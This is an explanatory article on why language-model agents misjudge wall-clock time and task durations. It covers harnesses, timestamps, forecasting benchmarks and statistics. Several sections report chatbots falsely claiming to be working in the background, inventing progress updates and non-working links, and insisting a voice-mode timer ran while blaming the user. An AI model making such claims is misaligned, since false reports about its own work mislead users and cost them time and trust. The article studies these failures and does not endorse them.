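# How language model agents misjudge wall-clock time and task durations

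## How a language model runs and what it can know about time

Large language models are programs that generate text, and chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code run on them. People often ask these systems how long a job will take, how far along it is, or how long it took, and the answers can be wrong by a factor of ten or far more. These errors are a nuisance in a chat, but they do more damage when the system schedules its own work or has to meet a deadline. Most experiments on the problem date from 2025 and 2026.

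One kind of error is a promise to deliver work later. In TechRadar's *I can’t actually keep working on a long, manual task like this*, an editor describes giving ChatGPT nine photographs of printed tables, with about 250 entries in all, to turn into a spreadsheet. ChatGPT wrote that its next message would contain a download link. An hour later nothing had arrived, and when the editor asked how much longer it would take, ChatGPT replied, "About 2–3 hours". The spreadsheet still hadn't arrived the next day.

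Coding agents tend to greatly overestimate how long their work will take. The blog post *coding agents sense of time* illustrates this with a typical exchange, not taken from a logged run, in which Claude Code estimates a few days for a database change, a week for the server side, and one to two weeks for the user interface, for a total of three to four weeks. The user types "go" and the agent finishes in eleven minutes. Assuming forty-hour weeks, the estimate is more than 600 times too long. The post also cites a report by Clinton Stark, in which Claude estimated "6-8 hours of coding time" for a phase and completed it in about ten minutes.

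After finishing a task, a model can instead underestimate how long it took. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o tools and several multi-step jobs, such as building a web page and refactoring old code, and then asked how long each had taken. Its answer was "30 seconds" for jobs that had run for ten minutes. An explanation of why models misjudge time has to account for this underestimate as well as the four-week plan.

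### Tokens, turns and the harness

A language model works on tokens, short chunks of text that are often a word or part of a word. From the tokens so far, $x_1, \dots, x_t$, it computes a probability for every possible next token:

$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

The surrounding software picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again, until it picks a token that marks the end of the reply. Nothing in the expression stands for time. The model uses the position of each token, but *coding agents sense of time* points out that position gives order, not elapsed seconds. If two transcripts match token for token, the model computes the same probabilities for both, even if one conversation took a minute and the other a week.

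A turn is one stretch of model activity, from receiving a message to ending the reply. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, call this the active state and contrast it with the standby state that follows, in which the model computes nothing until new input arrives. The transcript stays in storage, and the user's next message starts a new computation over the transcript and that message.

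This is why the spreadsheet never came. ChatGPT had written that "Stage 1 is in progress", and later told the TechRadar editor that the question about remaining time had "paused the build". Both statements were wrong because no process was running. A user on OpenAI's forum, in the thread *ChatGPT can’t give me a timeframe properly*, got an estimate of 30 to 45 seconds, and three hours later the chatbot was still quoting under a minute. It generated each estimate as new text, without a progress counter to base it on. Some products do run jobs in the background or on a schedule, but they need software outside the model to do it.

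That machinery belongs to the harness, the software that runs a model's tools, stores its transcript and determines when the model runs again. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are harnesses. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), a benchmark of how well agents estimate and control their own working time, uses "agent" to mean the model together with its harness. That usage makes sense here because much of what an agent can find out about time comes from the harness.

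Within a single turn, an agent works in a loop. The model writes a request to run a command, the harness runs it and appends the output to the transcript, and the model continues. A turn can last for hours this way. The model computes nothing while a command runs, so a long turn contains many gaps that don't show in the transcript unless something records them. A two-minute start-up and a two-hour scan can both appear as one tool call.

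Wall-clock time is physical time as an outside clock measures it. Token time is the number of tokens the model has read or generated, used as a stand-in for elapsed time.

### How time information reaches a model

A model's training text contains many durations, in recipes, project plans, bug trackers, and blog posts about a feature that took two weeks, and nearly all of them describe how long people take. Text about how fast AI agents work is scarcer, and it goes out of date as the agents speed up. A model trained on this material can acquire a human-time prior, a default expectation about durations based on how long people take.

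The model has to get everything else while it is in use. A chatbot's operator can put today's date in the system prompt, the block of instructions that precedes the conversation. This gives the model the date when the conversation starts, but a date written only once does not update as the session goes on.

Developers can give a model more information about time by adding a timestamp to each message. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) show how to do this. For models with public weights, they changed the chat template, the fixed pattern that wraps each message, so that the date and time to the second directly follow the marker that opens a message. They could not edit the templates of commercial models, so they put the same string at the start of the message text. In a variant, they gave the model the length of the gap between messages so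 that it did not have to calculate it. They note that agents get none of this information by default and treat the conversation as if no time had passed between messages, which they call temporal blindness. Even with timestamps on every message, a model learns only when messages arrived, not how long its current reply has been running.

Agents also get information about time from their tools' output. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko examined agents' logs and found time cues in every one. Test programs print lines such as "Finished in 2.34s". File listings, build logs and version histories contain dates, and an agent that lists a folder early in a run and again near the end could estimate the time between the two. The researchers also count the model's own remarks, such as a note that a step "should take about ten minutes", as a weaker kind of cue. These remarks are guesses, but they stay in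 the transcript alongside real measurements.

The most direct way for a model to learn the time is to call a clock. An agent with a command line can get the time from the operating system, and Ofengenden and Andriushchenko added a callable clock to tasks that came with no tools. A clock helps only when the model calls it. In one of their runs, Anthropic's model Fable 5.1, working in Codex, was told to spend 75 seconds on a graduate-level chemistry question. It reasoned for ten minutes before it first checked the clock, which it did "so I can pace this against the 1.25-minute window you asked for". It answered at 15 minutes. The clock was accurate, but the model had started counting from its first reading.

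Without a clock reading, a model can still estimate elapsed time from the amount of text, but how well this works depends on who wrote the text. Wang and colleagues point out that a user may think for a long while and type one line, or paste several pages in a second, so the length of a message is a poor guide to how long the user took over it. The length of the model's own text is a better guide because, at a steady generation speed, the time taken is proportional to the number of tokens.

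Developers can give a model more timing information than a standard chat does. *coding agents sense of time* recommends that the harness insert a line at every turn with the length of the session, the duration of the last tool call and the time since the user's previous message. *ChronoState* (2026) describes a system that feeds the model elapsed time as a number through a channel outside the prompt, so it never appears in the visible text.

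### What is normally missing

According to Garikaparthi, a model can get typical human task durations from training and the current time from a timestamp. It has no access to its own generation speed or the time elapsed during generation, so it cannot convert tokens into seconds. In his example, 200 tokens of code take 4 seconds on a data-centre graphics processor, 8 seconds through a provider's interface with network delay, and 20 seconds on a consumer card running a compressed version of the model. The text can be identical at all three speeds, which range from 10 to 50 tokens a second.

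Speed also depends on how many other requests the server is handling, and some providers sell the same model in a faster and a slower mode. An agent's total time also includes waiting for its tools, any other agents it calls and the user's replies. Runtime therefore depends on the whole setup, so even if a model had learned its speed on one machine, it would be wrong about its speed on another.

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko note that a language model has no internal clock and can only infer time from context. That doesn't rule out its learning roughly how long things take. They suggest that timestamped tool calls in training data might teach a model how long common tools take, and that its estimates might rest on some assumption about its own speed. Their experiments cannot tell these possibilities apart, and whether a model has learned a usable rule of thumb would have to be measured.

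### Described time and one's own time

A model can be good at solving problems about time and still be very bad at telling how long it has been working. If a question says that a meeting starts at 2:40 and lasts 95 minutes, it contains everything needed to work out when the meeting ends. Established benchmarks such as TRAM and Test of Time consist of problems of this sort, on the order of events, date arithmetic, typical durations and frequencies. The time a model has spent on a task may not appear anywhere in the text, so a high score on these benchmarks is poor evidence that the model can report it.

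The two can overlap. If a transcript has a timestamp at each end, a model can judge its own time by subtraction, the same skill it uses in the meeting problem. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko accept this overlap. They let agents use whatever tools are available to them and don't treat a correct answer as a sign of an inner clock. The first experiment of Wang and colleagues is ambiguous in the opposite direction. A model reads two finished conversations between users and chatbots and decides which reply took longer to generate. Success shows that the model connects length with duration, which it could do without any sense of how long its own replies take.

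### Three explanations and their predictions

The first candidate explanation is imitation. Models learned durations from text about people and repeat them when asked about themselves. This fits the four-week plan very well but fits GPT-4o's "30 seconds" badly, since no person refactors old code in half a minute. The model could have been copying people who write that chatbots answer in seconds, but then its estimate would not be based on how long people take.

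A second explanation is that the model has no clock. On this view, it might handle durations well if it had clock readings, but without them it guesses. This explains errors in both directions, but does not by itself explain why plans come out too long rather than too short.

The remaining explanation is that models have no stable sense of duration. A model may read a clock correctly and repeat the reading, but the reading would not inform its other judgments about time, such as its forecast of how long a task will take, its pace of work, or its decision about whether old information is still good. Each of these judgments would then vary separately, depending on how the user phrased the question.

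An experimenter can help separate these accounts by supplying a clock, asking about a human worker instead of the model, or removing the time cues from the transcript.

| Explanation | With a clock | Asking about a human instead | Without time cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitated human time scales | Forecasts stay too long, because a clock reading holds no information about future speed | Nearly the same number as for the model, or one that rises and falls with it | Estimates slide towards human durations, mostly too long |
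| No clock | Estimates of elapsed time become almost exact, and pacing improves | A better estimate than for the model, because training text documents human work | Errors grow in either direction, and what accuracy remains follows the amount of text |
| No stable sense of duration | The model reports the reading correctly, but its pacing and other decisions stay poor | Harmless rewording moves the answer about as much as the change of worker does | Answers scatter when the experimenter repeats or rephrases the question |

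Ofengenden and Andriushchenko built versions of all three changes. For the question about a human, they asked in 4,100 separate sessions how long a task would take "you", "a frontier AI agent" or "a skilled human professional". They also swapped "complete" for "finish" to see how much the estimate changes when the meaning stays the same. Without that control, a gap between the estimates for a model and a human would be hard to interpret.

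For elapsed time, they questioned agents about finished runs under five conditions, ordered here from most to least help: the session with an added tool that reports elapsed time, the session with its ordinary tools, the session with every tool off, a replay of the transcript through the model's API, and a replay without timestamps and other time cues. The last condition also removes the model's encrypted reasoning, which shortens the transcript. A drop in accuracy there could partly reflect the model having less text from which to estimate how long the run took.

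Imitation and the lack of a clock can both contribute, and *coding agents sense of time* treats them as independent causes. They would also reinforce each other, since a model that never sees how long its work took can't correct a prior based on human durations. The post proposes that the harness write the duration of every task to a file and show the model the latest entries before it forecasts the next one. This remedy would also serve as a test. If the forecasts then drop to machine scale, the model was using human durations only because it lacked data on its own. If it still forecasts weeks after seeing the record, the prior is overriding the evidence, and giving the model a clock will not fix its forecasts.

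## Promises to report back later

Unlike a coding agent that quotes four weeks and finishes the work in eleven minutes, a chatbot that promises to report back later has often done nothing, and the user may wait for days before finding out. Complaints about this on OpenAI's forum go back to at least late 2024. In *ChatGPT promises to come back but never does*, Andrew wrote that GPT-4o would say it would return with finished code, but it never did. When he prompted it, he got nonsense and assurances that it would behave better in future.

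### How a promise fails

The request is usually for something big, such as a simulation, the text for a website or a long transcription. In the case TechRadar described in January 2026, the promise followed what looked like sensible planning. ChatGPT told the editor that he could get his spreadsheet by putting the photographs through the text recognition in Google Docs, or that it could transcribe them itself in stages. It strongly recommended the staged version, saying there would be "No mangled names. No missing dates." The editor agreed, and ChatGPT promised him the download link.

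That reply ended the turn, and ChatGPT did nothing more until the editor typed something. As a member of OpenAI's forum explained in the thread *Simulations and GPT lies about its capabilities and wastes weeks with promises*, the send button turns into a stop symbol while the model is generating, so a user who sees no stop symbol can tell that nothing is running.

When the user comes back and asks how the work is going, the model's context contains the plan, the promise and the question, but no record of any work. A progress report is a natural continuation of that text, even if no work has been done. In the same thread, a user describes asking GPT-4o to compare two versions of an equation from fluid dynamics. It said that it would run simulations and that they would take 10 to 20 days. It gave preliminary conclusions, said the tables and charts were complete, and then put off delivery for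 more than a week, saying it was double-checking the results. After nearly a month it said that it could not do the job. ChatGPT told another user, who had asked for a radio play, that the first steps were finished but that refining the voices was taking longer than expected. It later supplied links that looked like Google Drive addresses but did not work.

One member posted a dated list of missed deliveries. It shows a request for website text on 22 October 2024, an estimate of 24 to 48 hours on 24 October, and missed deadlines on the 26th and 29th. The exact dates are doubtful because ChatGPT compiled the list at the user's request, probably without timestamps. When the user finally demanded whatever was ready, ChatGPT returned two paragraphs, presumably written on the spot, that reworded the user's own material.

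Many of these exchanges end in a confession, which can be as unfounded as the progress reports. One example is the claim that the TechRadar editor's question had paused the build. The model can also make another promise after confessing. When the fluid dynamics user carried on in the same chat, ChatGPT offered another analysis that it said would take ten days.

Asking for work in pieces that each fit into one reply helps. TechRadar's editor got his data by having ChatGPT transcribe one page at a time into separate files. In Andrew's thread, one member said that asking "How's it going?" or something similar usually got the model to resume the task, but another tried this for two days and got only more promises.

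Coding agents can fail in the same way, even though they have the tools to do the work. In *GPT 5 responds with report back when done*, Phillip_Loacker described the problem in a version of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, dated 8 August 2025. Given a bigger task, GPT-5 would write that it had started and would inform him when it was done, and then the thread ended. A reply without a tool call normally ends an agent's turn, so a reply that only promises to report back stops the work. Loacker could not always reproduce the fault, and his company's account prevented him from sharing the details that a respondent needed to investigate it. The discussion closed without a diagnosis.

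### How often it happens

These forum accounts are evidence that the behaviour occurs but not of how often, because people post when something has gone wrong. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) used automated graders to count ChatGPT replies in which the model falsely told the user that it was working in the background. It found 8.3 such replies per 100,000 (about one in 12,000) for GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and 16.0 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and January 2026.

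The drop between the two models may not mean much. The samples held about 700,000 and 200,000 conversations, so if the graders judged one reply in each, the rates are based on roughly 58 and 32 cases. Williams and colleagues also found that rates of misbehaviour often vary more during one model's deployment than they change when the next model arrives.

The rate is low partly because most replies answer questions that don't call for a promise. It is probably much higher among requests for long jobs. The researchers left out Codex and also conversations with file attachments, and the attachment rule would probably exclude a job like the TechRadar spreadsheet. They considered only "Thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, so the count does not cover GPT-4o, the model in several of the forum complaints.

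OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report on GPT-5.2, lists false claims of background work as a type of deception. It gives a deception rate of 1.6% for GPT-5.2 in real traffic, compared with 7.7% for GPT-5.1. Both rates also cover invented citations, misreported tool results and several other types of deception, so they don't measure false promises alone. False claims that the work is already finished seem to be much more common. Williams and colleagues found 259.1 such claims per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, about 31 times the rate of false claims of background work.

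### The voice-mode timer

A timer is about the simplest promise to report back. In the Tom's Guide article *ChatGPT makes this glaring mistake with total confidence*, a writer describes telling ChatGPT's voice mode that she was baking cookies and asking for a ten-minute timer. It said it had started one and would tell her when the time was up. Half an hour later it had not alerted her, and when she questioned it, ChatGPT claimed to have timed the ten minutes perfectly.

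The problem became widely known through a video by the TikTok creator Husk, who asked ChatGPT's voice mode to time him running a mile. Landymore's *Sam Altman Watches Awkwardly As He's Shown Bizarre ChatGPT Issue* reports that Husk told it to stop only seconds later. ChatGPT said he had taken over ten minutes and insisted that the mistake was his.

The podcast *Mostly Human* showed the video to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in an interview. CleanTechnica's *AI Keeps Claiming To Know Stuff It Doesn’t* (2026) covered the interview on 13 April. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says It’ll Take Another Year* reports that he called the problem "a known issue" and said that the voice model had no way to start a timer. His estimate was "Maybe another year before something like that works well." Husk then played this clip to ChatGPT, which answered that some voice models might not have all the capabilities,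 "but I do." It then timed another mile at 7 minutes and 42 seconds, although Husk had declared the mile finished almost immediately.

Both results are believable times for a person to run a mile, but neither reflects the few seconds that had passed. A model that imitates human time scales and has no clock would produce such results. The lack of a clock does not explain ChatGPT's continued claims that it had a timer.

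OpenAI has since released new voice models. Engadget's *ChatGPT's new voice mode will slow down if you tell it to*, from July 2026, describes GPT-Live-1, which can listen and speak at the same time. The earlier voice mode had to wait for the user to stop talking. OpenAI claims that this change helps the model "maintain a better sense of time". GPT-Live-1 can also hand requests to other models, which work in the background while the conversation continues. Neither feature is a timer, and Engadget does not mention one, so it is unclear whether GPT-Live-1 would pass Husk's test.

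### Errors about time and errors about capability

In the cookie timer case, the error was ChatGPT's false claim that it would alert the user after ten minutes, not a misjudgement of how long ten minutes last. A clock alone would not have fixed this, because something also has to start the model again when the time is up.

Many promises to report back later combine a claim about time with a claim about what the system can do, and either claim can be false even if the other is true.

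| Statement | Is the time right? | Can the system do it? |
|---|---|---|
| The spreadsheet will take another two to three hours | No, because no work is under way | Not in the background |
| A ten-minute timer is running and will go off | Yes | No |
| The mile took 7 minutes and 42 seconds | No | No, it has no timer |
| A coding job will take three to four weeks, and the agent does it in eleven minutes | No | Yes |

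Users in the simulations thread call the false promises lies, which goes further than the evidence. Williams and colleagues' graders counted a statement as a fabricated fact only if the model's reasoning indicated that it was untrue. The definition of claimed background work has no such condition, so it covers both a model whose reasoning notes that nothing is running and one whose reasoning assumes that a background job is running.

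### Where the promises come from

There is little evidence on causes, and it is mostly users' guesses. One possible cause is that models imitate how people write to each other. People often answer a big request with "I'll get back to you by Thursday" and then do the work without writing about it. Such correspondence, when used as training data, contains the promise and the later delivery but little or nothing in between. This would explain why the delays resemble a contractor's, with 24 to 48 hours for a text, a round of double-checking and one step that overruns. One forum member wrote that a user who waits for ChatGPT to finish is "roleplaying manager with it". Imitation may also explain why models give timelines in the weeks a human would need.

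Training that rewards agreeable replies could also contribute. TechRadar's editor suspected that the false promises came from ChatGPT's "built-in urge to be helpful". If people rate replies one at a time, a confident promise can beat an honest refusal, because the rater scores it before the file fails to arrive. Fortune reported a related problem at OpenAI, quoting Altman's admission that updates had made GPT-4o's personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", though he was talking about its tone. An urge to please also explains some of the cases badly. GPT-5 in Cursor would have pleased Loacker more by starting on the code, and GPT-4o, which returned to its task after a nudge, could evidently have done at least part of the work straight away.

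The model may also lack information about the product it is running in. The same model can run in products with and without support for background jobs, and it has to learn which kind it is in from the harness's instructions and tools. Loacker guessed that GPT-5 was trying to use a feature that worked only in ChatGPT's interface, although he had seen DeepSeek's model stop in the same way. A member of OpenAI's forum suggested that training with tools like ChatGPT's code tool, which could run a program for up to 60 seconds, had taught the model to ask users to wait, and that it kept doing so when it had no suitable tool to call.

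Telling the model about its limits did not always solve the problem, which suggests that missing information is not the whole cause. One member of Andrew's thread found that a reminder helped. But ChatGPT made the new ten-day offer to the fluid dynamics user after writing that it lacked the capability, and the voice model did not change its answer to Husk after hearing Altman deny that it had a timer. Imitation seems the strongest of these explanations because it accounts for the excuses as well as the promise, but nobody in these accounts tested it against the others.

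### Products that can report back

"I'll let you know when it's done" can be true if a process continues after the turn ends and some event then restarts the model or delivers the result. ChatGPT now has features that do this. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) describe scheduled tasks, which can run once or repeatedly. For a one-time task, the software starts the model at the chosen time without waiting for the user to write. Free users can have three active tasks, but these use "flexible scheduling windows", which may be too imprecise for short timers, such as one for baking cookies.

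An event can also start a task. Since August 2026, Plus and Pro subscribers have been able to ask ChatGPT Work, which carries out tasks in apps and on websites, to respond when a Gmail message arrives, someone posts in a Slack channel or a GitHub pull request changes. The app notifies ChatGPT through a webhook, an automatic message from one program to another, so ChatGPT does not have to keep checking. ChatGPT Work can also continue a job on a website after the user has stepped away.

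These features make the promise true only if the model uses them. A model in a product with scheduled tasks can still write that it will report back without creating one. The background agent also has to be good enough at the job. TechRadar's editor knew that ChatGPT's Agent mode could work in the background but considered such agents unreliable for tasks that involve hours of reading dense scanned tables.

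The *Qwen-Audio-Agent Technical Report* (2026) describes how a voice agent can back a promise to report later with an actual background task. The part of the system that talks to the user makes a tool call containing the objective, the constraints and references to any inputs. The call must include everything relevant because the background worker does not automatically receive the conversation. The harness creates a task record and immediately returns an identifier, so the conversation can continue while the job waits or runs. The record holds the job's status (queued, running, completed, failed or cancelled), its progress and outputs, and any request for information or permission.

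When the user asks how the job is going, the agent can look up this record instead of inventing a plausible update. The harness tracks delivery separately from the work, so if a finished result fails to reach the user, the harness can resend it without repeating the job. The record does not include a finishing time, so the agent may still guess when the user asks how much longer the job will take.

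## Forecasting how long a task will take

Researchers test whether a model can predict how long a task will take by asking it for a forecast, letting it do the task and comparing the forecast with the actual time. They have done this with tasks that take seconds and tasks that take hours. Most forecasts are too long, but the error is usually far smaller than in the four-week plan for work that took eleven minutes.

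### Tasks that take seconds

Garikaparthi gave four models 68 tasks in English, including coding, debugging, summarising, reasoning and creative writing. The easiest was writing a program that prints "hello world", and one of the hardest was writing a regular-expression engine, which searches text for patterns. GPT-5 and GPT-4o ran on OpenAI's servers. OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, two small models with public weights, ran on a data-centre graphics processor. Most tasks took between 1 and 90 seconds.

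The prompt contained a description of the task and the question "How long will it take you to complete this?" It also included an instruction to answer in seconds, with "30 seconds" and "2 minutes" as examples of the format. Garikaparthi then ran the task and measured the time from sending the request to the end of the reply.

| Model | Median of forecast divided by runtime | Correlation between forecast and runtime |
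|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.11 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 3.60 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| OLMo3-7B | 0.55 | −0.06 |

The paper's headline finding, that models overestimate task time by four to seven times, holds only for GPT-5 and GPT-4o. The two open models, Qwen3-8B and OLMo3-7B, usually underestimated, though some large overestimates raised their mean ratios of forecast to actual time to 2.66 and 1.48. Neither model's forecasts correlated significantly with its runtimes. OLMo3-7B forecast 1.79 times the time it needed for easy tasks, but only 0.39 times what it needed for the hardest ones. A model that gave nearly the same forecast for every task would produce this pattern, and the speed of its computer would determine whether its forecasts were too high or too low on average.

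The examples in the prompt could have inflated the forecasts. Easy tasks took the OpenAI models roughly three to eight seconds, so a forecast copied from the "30 seconds" example would be about four to ten times too high. Garikaparthi did not try the prompt with other examples.

He did vary how long the models reasoned. GPT-5's median overshoot fell from 7.78 times at minimal reasoning effort to 3.78 times at high effort. He argues that this happened because the extra reasoning brought the length of the runs closer to the forecasts, not because the forecasts improved. Qwen3-8B has an optional thinking mode that multiplies its output by three to five. Turning it on lowered the median ratio from 0.78 to 0.59, so the model did not allow for the time its own reasoning would take.

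Feedback had a bigger effect. After Garikaparthi told GPT-5 how far off it had been on one task, its average overestimate fell from 13.2 times on the previous five tasks to 2.3 times on five new ones. Some of the drop may come from the choice of tasks, and individual forecasts were still off by a factor of two to four. He concludes that the model cannot reliably apply a correction factor. But one measured runtime is very little to calibrate from, and the size of the drop suggests that GPT-5 overestimates partly because it gets no feedback on how long its work took.

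### Which of two tasks takes longer

A model that estimates durations poorly might still predict which of two tasks will take it longer. When Garikaparthi paired tasks at random, the models nearly always chose correctly, since one task often took two to four times as long as the other. He then made 26 harder pairs. In five, the durations differed by less than 5%, and another ten paired different kinds of task that took similar times. In the remaining 11, the task he had labelled more complex took less time. For example, FizzBuzz, a beginner's programming exercise, took 4.7 seconds, while swapping two variables, which he had labelled simpler, took 20.3 seconds.

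The models scored between 46% and 58% across all 26 pairs, about the same as guessing. GPT-5 scored 18% on the 11 pairs with misleading labels. Garikaparthi treats this as the key result because it is significantly below chance, and concludes that GPT-5 judges duration by how difficult a task looks.

That may be right, but 18% is only 2 correct answers out of 11. Random guessing would do this badly about one time in 30, and would get three or fewer right about one time in nine. The other three models got five or six of the 11 right, so they showed no such tendency. Several of the pairs were also very close, including one where the tasks took 8.3 and 8.4 seconds.

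If GPT-5 does rely on difficulty, it is using a rule that often works. Garikaparthi chose these 11 pairs because the rule fails on them, so the score does not measure how often GPT-5 would misorder ordinary tasks. The random pairs suggest it would rarely do so when the difference is large.

### Six jobs with tools

Garikaparthi also had GPT-5 and GPT-4o forecast how long his six multi-step tool-use jobs, including a data analysis and a test suite, would take. GPT-5 completed each job in 41 to 75 seconds but forecast between 4 and 25 minutes. Its forecasts were 5.9 to 9.5 times too long for five of the jobs and 26 times too long for the test suite.

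GPT-4o's forecasts were 11 and 15 times too long for two jobs that lasted 8 and 12 seconds. Its other four runs lasted about 610 seconds each, and its forecasts for those were 0.4, 0.5, 0.8 and 2.0 times the runtime. The paper summarises the agentic forecasts as five to ten times off, which doesn't describe these four. GPT-4o completed only a third of the jobs, and the similar lengths of the four runs suggest that a ten-minute limit cut them off. Its forecasts for these runs, roughly 4 to 20 minutes, were similar to GPT-5's. The forecasts may have been close to the runtimes only because GPT-4o got stuck for long enough.

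### AgentTime

The AgentTime benchmark, from October 2026, tests longer work in the harnesses people use. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko took its 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks. The tasks include graduate-level science questions, software repairs, PowerPoint editing, replicating a research paper and training a language model. The researchers removed the original time limits, so the agent alone decided when it was done. This gives the agent's natural runtime, which is the time it takes when nobody requests a particular duration.

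Each run started in a fresh container, an isolated software environment. A supervisor program outside the container timed the run from when it delivered the task until the agent's session ended. The agent could check the time from inside the container, but it could not see or change the recorded runtime.

The main experiments used Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in Codex, all at maximum reasoning effort. The agent made its forecast in a separate session from the run, so the forecast could not influence how long the agent worked. The prompt asked how long the task would take "you", in minutes.

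| | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts that were too high | 63% | 83% | 66% |
| Median forecast | 15 min | 15 min | 15 min |
| Median natural runtime | 13 min | 6 min | 10 min |
| Typical deviation | 2.6× | 3.8× | 2.9× |
| Constant bias | 1.3× | about 3× | 1.4× |
| Compression exponent | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.12 |

Typical deviation is the geometric mean of the factor by which forecasts miss, so a forecast of double the runtime and a forecast of half the runtime both count as 2. Constant bias is the geometric mean of forecast divided by runtime, so those two errors cancel out. If all of an agent's forecasts were too high, the two figures would be equal.

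They are fairly close for Sol, so a user could remove much of its error by dividing its forecasts by three. This would not work for Fable, which errs in both directions. Dividing all its forecasts by 1.3 could not bring its typical deviation below about 2.0, because this reduces each miss by a factor of 1.3 at most.

All three agents have a median forecast of 15 minutes, although Sol typically finishes in less than half that time. The agents seem to have judged the size of the task without allowing for how quickly they work. Sol would then have the largest bias simply because it stops soonest.

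These errors are small compared with the four-week plan. One reason may be that newer models forecast better. Another may be that both experiments specified a unit, seconds or minutes, whereas an agent that writes a project plan unprompted can choose days or weeks. Neither experiment tested how much the unit matters. Some answers in AgentTime were still odd. Astra forecast 80 hours for one task, and Fable forecast zero minutes for two tasks and gave no number for six others.

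An agent that makes these errors may still be able to keep time while it works. When users request a particular duration, Astra's typical deviation from it is only 1.18.

### The compression exponent

A typical deviation of 3 could come from an agent that always triples the right answer or from one that gives the same answer for every task. To tell them apart, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko fit a line to the logarithms of the forecasts and runtimes:

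$$\log \hat{T} = \alpha + \beta \log T + \varepsilon$$

Here $\hat{T}$ is the forecast, $T$ is the natural runtime, $\alpha$ sets the overall level of the forecasts and $\varepsilon$ is the scatter around the line. The slope $\beta$ is the compression exponent. If $\beta$ is 0, the forecasts do not change with runtime, and if it is 1, they grow in proportion to runtime.

If one task takes $k$ times as long as another, the line predicts a forecast $k^{\beta}$ times as long. With an exponent of 0.24, a task that takes 16 times as long gets a forecast only $16^{0.24} \approx 1.9$ times as long. An agent that forecast an hour for a ten-minute job would forecast just under two hours for a job that takes 2 hours 40 minutes, so it would overestimate the short job sixfold and underestimate the long one.

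Fable's and Sol's exponent of 0.89 would make the forecast for the longer task about 12 times longer, and Astra's 1.12 would make it about 22 times longer. The 95% interval is 0.78 to 0.99 for Fable, 0.78 to 1.01 for Sol and 0.97 to 1.29 for Astra, so all three forecast roughly in proportion to runtime. An exponent of 1 does not make the forecasts accurate, because an agent that always forecast twice the runtime would also have an exponent of 1.

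### Why earlier forecasts were nearly flat

The exponent of 0.24 comes from an earlier study by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko that used only ProgramBench. In this benchmark, an agent gets a compiled program and its documentation and has to work without internet access to write a new program that behaves the same way. Claude Opus 4.8 ran in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex. Each had to print a forecast in minutes as its first line and then do the task in the same turn.

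Opus's forecasts averaged 99 minutes and its runs 85, while GPT-5.5's forecasts averaged 72 minutes and its runs only 17.5. 64% of Opus's forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the runtime, compared with 1% for GPT-5.5. But both models forecast around an hour and a half for nearly every task, with exponents of only 0.24 for Opus and 0.19 for GPT-5.5. Opus's forecasts were closer because its runs happened to take about that long. On runs that took Opus less than 25 minutes, it overshot by about as much as GPT-5.5 did on the same tasks.

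The full suite gave exponents between 0.89 and 1.12, and an obvious explanation is its wider range of tasks. Opus's ProgramBench runs lasted between 10 and 177 minutes, and GPT-5.5's between 5 and 38. AgentTime includes exam questions that an agent can answer in under a minute and research jobs that can take it hours.

A narrow range does not flatten the line by itself. If forecasts rose in proportion to runtime, a short stretch of the line would have the same slope and would just be harder to measure. The slope falls when runtimes also vary for reasons that nobody could forecast, such as a bug that costs an agent half an hour in one run and never appears in the next. Suppose the log runtimes have a variance $V_{\text{task}}$ from predictable differences between tasks and $V_{\text{run}}$ from this kind of luck. Then

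$$\beta_{\text{measured}} = \beta \, \frac{V_{\text{task}}}{V_{\text{task}} + V_{\text{run}}}$$

Luck hardly matters in a suite with very short and very long tasks, because $V_{\text{task}}$ is large, but it can account for most of the variance among tasks of similar length. To lower a true exponent of 0.89 to 0.24, luck would have to account for 73% of the variance, and to lower it to 0.19, 79%, which are high but possible shares. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko do not report how much the runtime varies when an agent repeats a ProgramBench task, so the size of this effect is unknown.

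Extending the ProgramBench lines to the tasks in the full suite also tests the explanation. Opus's line would give a forecast of about an hour for a 13-minute task, the median for Fable. GPT-5.5's line would give about the same for a 6-minute task, the median for Sol. The actual median forecast was 15 minutes, so the newer agents do not guess an hour and a half for everything, and the flat guesses were probably specific to rebuilding programs.

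This also means the high exponents could come from recognising types of task. An agent might forecast 2 minutes for every exam question and 90 minutes for every program. If the questions take about 1 minute and the programs about 45, its exponent over both groups will be close to 1, even though it cannot tell long questions from short ones or big programs from small ones. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko fit one line per agent across all 18 sources, so their fit cannot rule this out. A separate exponent for each source would show whether the agents can distinguish between tasks of the same type.

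The studies differ in more than the range. The early one used older models, and an agent that has to print its forecast first has probably not opened the program yet. A follow-up collected forecasts from Opus 5 and Sol in separate sessions. Some sessions got only the task prompt, others also got the documentation, and others could explore the program with tools. However, the extra information did not consistently reduce the error, and it made Sol's forecasts longer.

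Sol also tended to stop after about thirty minutes on these tasks, almost regardless of the program's complexity, so a forecast based on complexity would fail for such an agent. The wider range probably explains much of the rise in the exponents, but mainly because it brings in different types of task.

### Forecasting tokens and money

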